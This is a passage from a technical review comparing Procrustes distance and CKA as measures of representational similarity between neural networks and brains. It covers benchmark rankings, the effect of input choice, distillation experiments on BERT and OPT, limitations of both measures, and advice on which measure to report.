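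The Procrustes measure's lead of 0.06 over CKA could also depend on how the scores were expressed. The Procrustes similarity was 1 minus the normalized Procrustes distance. If the study used ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, another form of the measure, such as the angle, would give a different result.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, reached the opposite ranking with a different criterion. They measured how well each method groups 35 vision models, all trained on the same ImageNet images, by architecture and training method. CKA had a d′ of 3.91, just behind representational similarity analysis at 3.95. Procrustes scored lower, between a neuron-matching method at 3.59 and linear regression.

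This result provides little evidence about function. In the study by Bo and colleagues, behavior barely distinguished architectures, and even the best behavioral measure had a d′ of only 0.65. A measure that separates model families well may therefore be responding to differences that hardly affect behavior.

Wu and colleagues also used a different Procrustes score. They fitted the rotation on part of the data, applied it to the rest, and averaged the correlations between matched neurons. This score weights every neuron equally, whereas Procrustes distance gives more weight to neurons with larger variance.

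### The choice of inputs

In October 2026, Khaous and Wisniewski argued that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of measure. They compared speech representations with the acoustic positions of vowels, partly to test whether pretrained models match these positions better than simple spectral features do.

The pretrained models did better on both measures, by 0.0289 on CKA and 0.0117 on Procrustes. Because the measures have different scales, Khaous and Wisniewski divided each gap by the distance between the average untrained network's score and a perfect score. The resulting gaps were 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

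They then varied the vowels, using representational similarity analysis as the measure. The gap differed by 0.146 on average between two random sets of five English vowels, more than twice the effect of 0.0545 they were trying to measure. The number of vowels made almost no difference to the average gap. The choice of layer also mattered. Reporting each model at its best layer, which favors models with many layers, accounted for 46% of the typical margin over the spectral features.

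The argument is weaker for rankings than for the size of a gap. As shown earlier, changing the vowels disturbed the rankings more than changing the measure did, but only when there were very few vowels. The vowel-set experiment also covers only English, the only language in the sample with enough vowel categories.

*Dogs aren't Cars* reports a related problem with images. When the images span many categories, differences between categories dominate CKA, which then mostly reflects that both models can do the task. The lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA scores. Using only images of dog breeds removed the differences between broad categories and revealed disagreements between models within a category. Procrustes similarity would probably reduce this effect but not eliminate it, since large components still count more than small ones.

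### Procrustes distance as a training target

If Procrustes distance captures more of what matters in a representation than CKA does, a student model trained to minimize its Procrustes distance from a teacher should learn more. Bhattarai and colleagues tested this in a 2025 distillation study. The teacher was BERT large, with 24 layers, and the student was BERT base with half of its 12 layers removed. They aligned the models' middle layers using either Procrustes distance or CKA. The students also learned from the teacher's outputs, with or without the correct labels.

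The table shows results on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence implies another (RTE), and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in percent.

| Training signals | Layer measure | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs and labels | Procrustes | 54.97 | 65.70 | 83.5 |
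| Teacher's outputs and labels | CKA | 52.04 | 64.62 | 81.3 |
| Teacher's outputs only | Procrustes | 51.03 | 63.37 | 79.1 |
| Teacher's outputs only | CKA | 52.03 | 64.62 | 81.1 |

Procrustes tracked function better than CKA on all three tasks with labels, but worse on all three without labels.

Some of the differences are small. On RTE, Procrustes leads by 1.08 points, which is three of the 277 sentence pairs in the standard validation set. Bhattarai and colleagues tested whether each distilled model differed significantly from a student trained only on the labels, but they did not test the Procrustes and CKA models against each other.

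In the instruction-following experiment, a 13-billion-parameter OPT model was distilled into a 1.3-billion-parameter one. Distillation with Procrustes scored higher than distillation with CKA on all three test sets, but by only 0.11, 0.02 and 0.03 points on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

A synthetic experiment gives clearer evidence that optimizing for CKA and optimizing for Procrustes distance preserve different structure. The teacher had 22,026 nearly perpendicular vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and the student had 500 dimensions. Optimizing for CKA produced a nearly maximal CKA score, but many of the student's vectors were no longer nearly perpendicular. Optimizing for Procrustes distance kept many more of them nearly perpendicular. This matches the earlier finding that optimization can produce a high CKA score without reproducing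 low-variance structure.

### Differences that both measures miss

Switching from CKA to Procrustes doesn't always help. In the digit-recognition experiment by Bertram and colleagues described earlier, neither measure changed significantly when neurons specialized in single digits. But over 20 random seeds, a measure of how the neurons' response profiles relate to one another, based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance, fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

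This critique, from May 2026, also covers recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. Bertram and colleagues compared subsets of the recorded neurons with the full population. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons gave similarity scores close to the maximum, and CKA stayed high even when they chose the neurons at random. High similarity between a model and a brain region may therefore reflect a small part of the region, and the remaining neurons could be doing something else.

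Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, describe another limitation. Procrustes and CKA both depend on straight-line geometry, so they give a large difference between a network that represents its inputs as points on a flat sheet and one that represents them on the same sheet rolled into a spiral, even though distances along the sheet are identical. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also found the opposite error, in which common measures give high similarity between networks trained in the "rich" and "lazy" regimes. Hidden features change substantially during training in the rich regime and barely change in the lazy one. Their proposed measure, which compares how each network stretches small changes in its input, does distinguish the two regimes.

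### Which measure to use

The evidence that Procrustes tracks function better than CKA is modest. Procrustes gave steadier results in 2021, but its lead came mostly from tests that deleted small components and from one benchmark on fine-tuned BERT models. Researchers who prefer Procrustes can also point to its greater sensitivity to small components, but its correlation with behavior is only 0.06 higher than CKA's. On ReSi's tests of function, CKA was ahead in four of six comparisons.

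The evidence favors CKA for matching layers across seeds. Kornblith and colleagues found this in 2019, and Balogh and Jelasity found it again on ResNet-18. Both studies assume that layers at the same depth should match. This is reasonable for identical architectures, but matching layers by depth does not test whether they perform the same function. CKA's advantage is also much less reliable on transformers.

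Researchers can also report both Procrustes distance and CKA. ReSi's changing rankings support Davari and colleagues' advice to use several measures. Wu and colleagues merge the scores from several measures into one network of similarities, which separated model families more clearly than any one measure did. Reporting two scores is most useful when researchers decide beforehand how they will interpret a disagreement. Otherwise they can emphasize whichever score supports their hypothesis.

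Yamins and Nayebi expect the choice of measure to matter less for networks that solve hard tasks. They base this mainly on theorems, including the one described earlier about matching individual neurons. They also prove that a nearly perfect CKA guarantees a good Procrustes alignment after rescaling. The theorems assume that networks have no redundant neurons, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains meet this condition.

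Copying a neuron adds no information but changes both scores. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and another has ten copies of the first neuron and one of the second. The variances along the two shared directions are 1 and 1 in the first network, and 10 and 1 in the second. CKA is 0.774 and Procrustes similarity is 0.887, although linear regression can perfectly reconstruct each network from the other. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing such redundancy before comparing networks.

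Yamins and Nayebi also predict that ridge regression should track behavior better than CKA among networks that perform hard tasks well. Bo and colleagues found that CKA did much better than regression, but Yamins and Nayebi attribute that result to the untrained and weak networks in the comparison. Repeating the study with only high-performing models would test this explanation and show whether Procrustes keeps its small lead over CKA.
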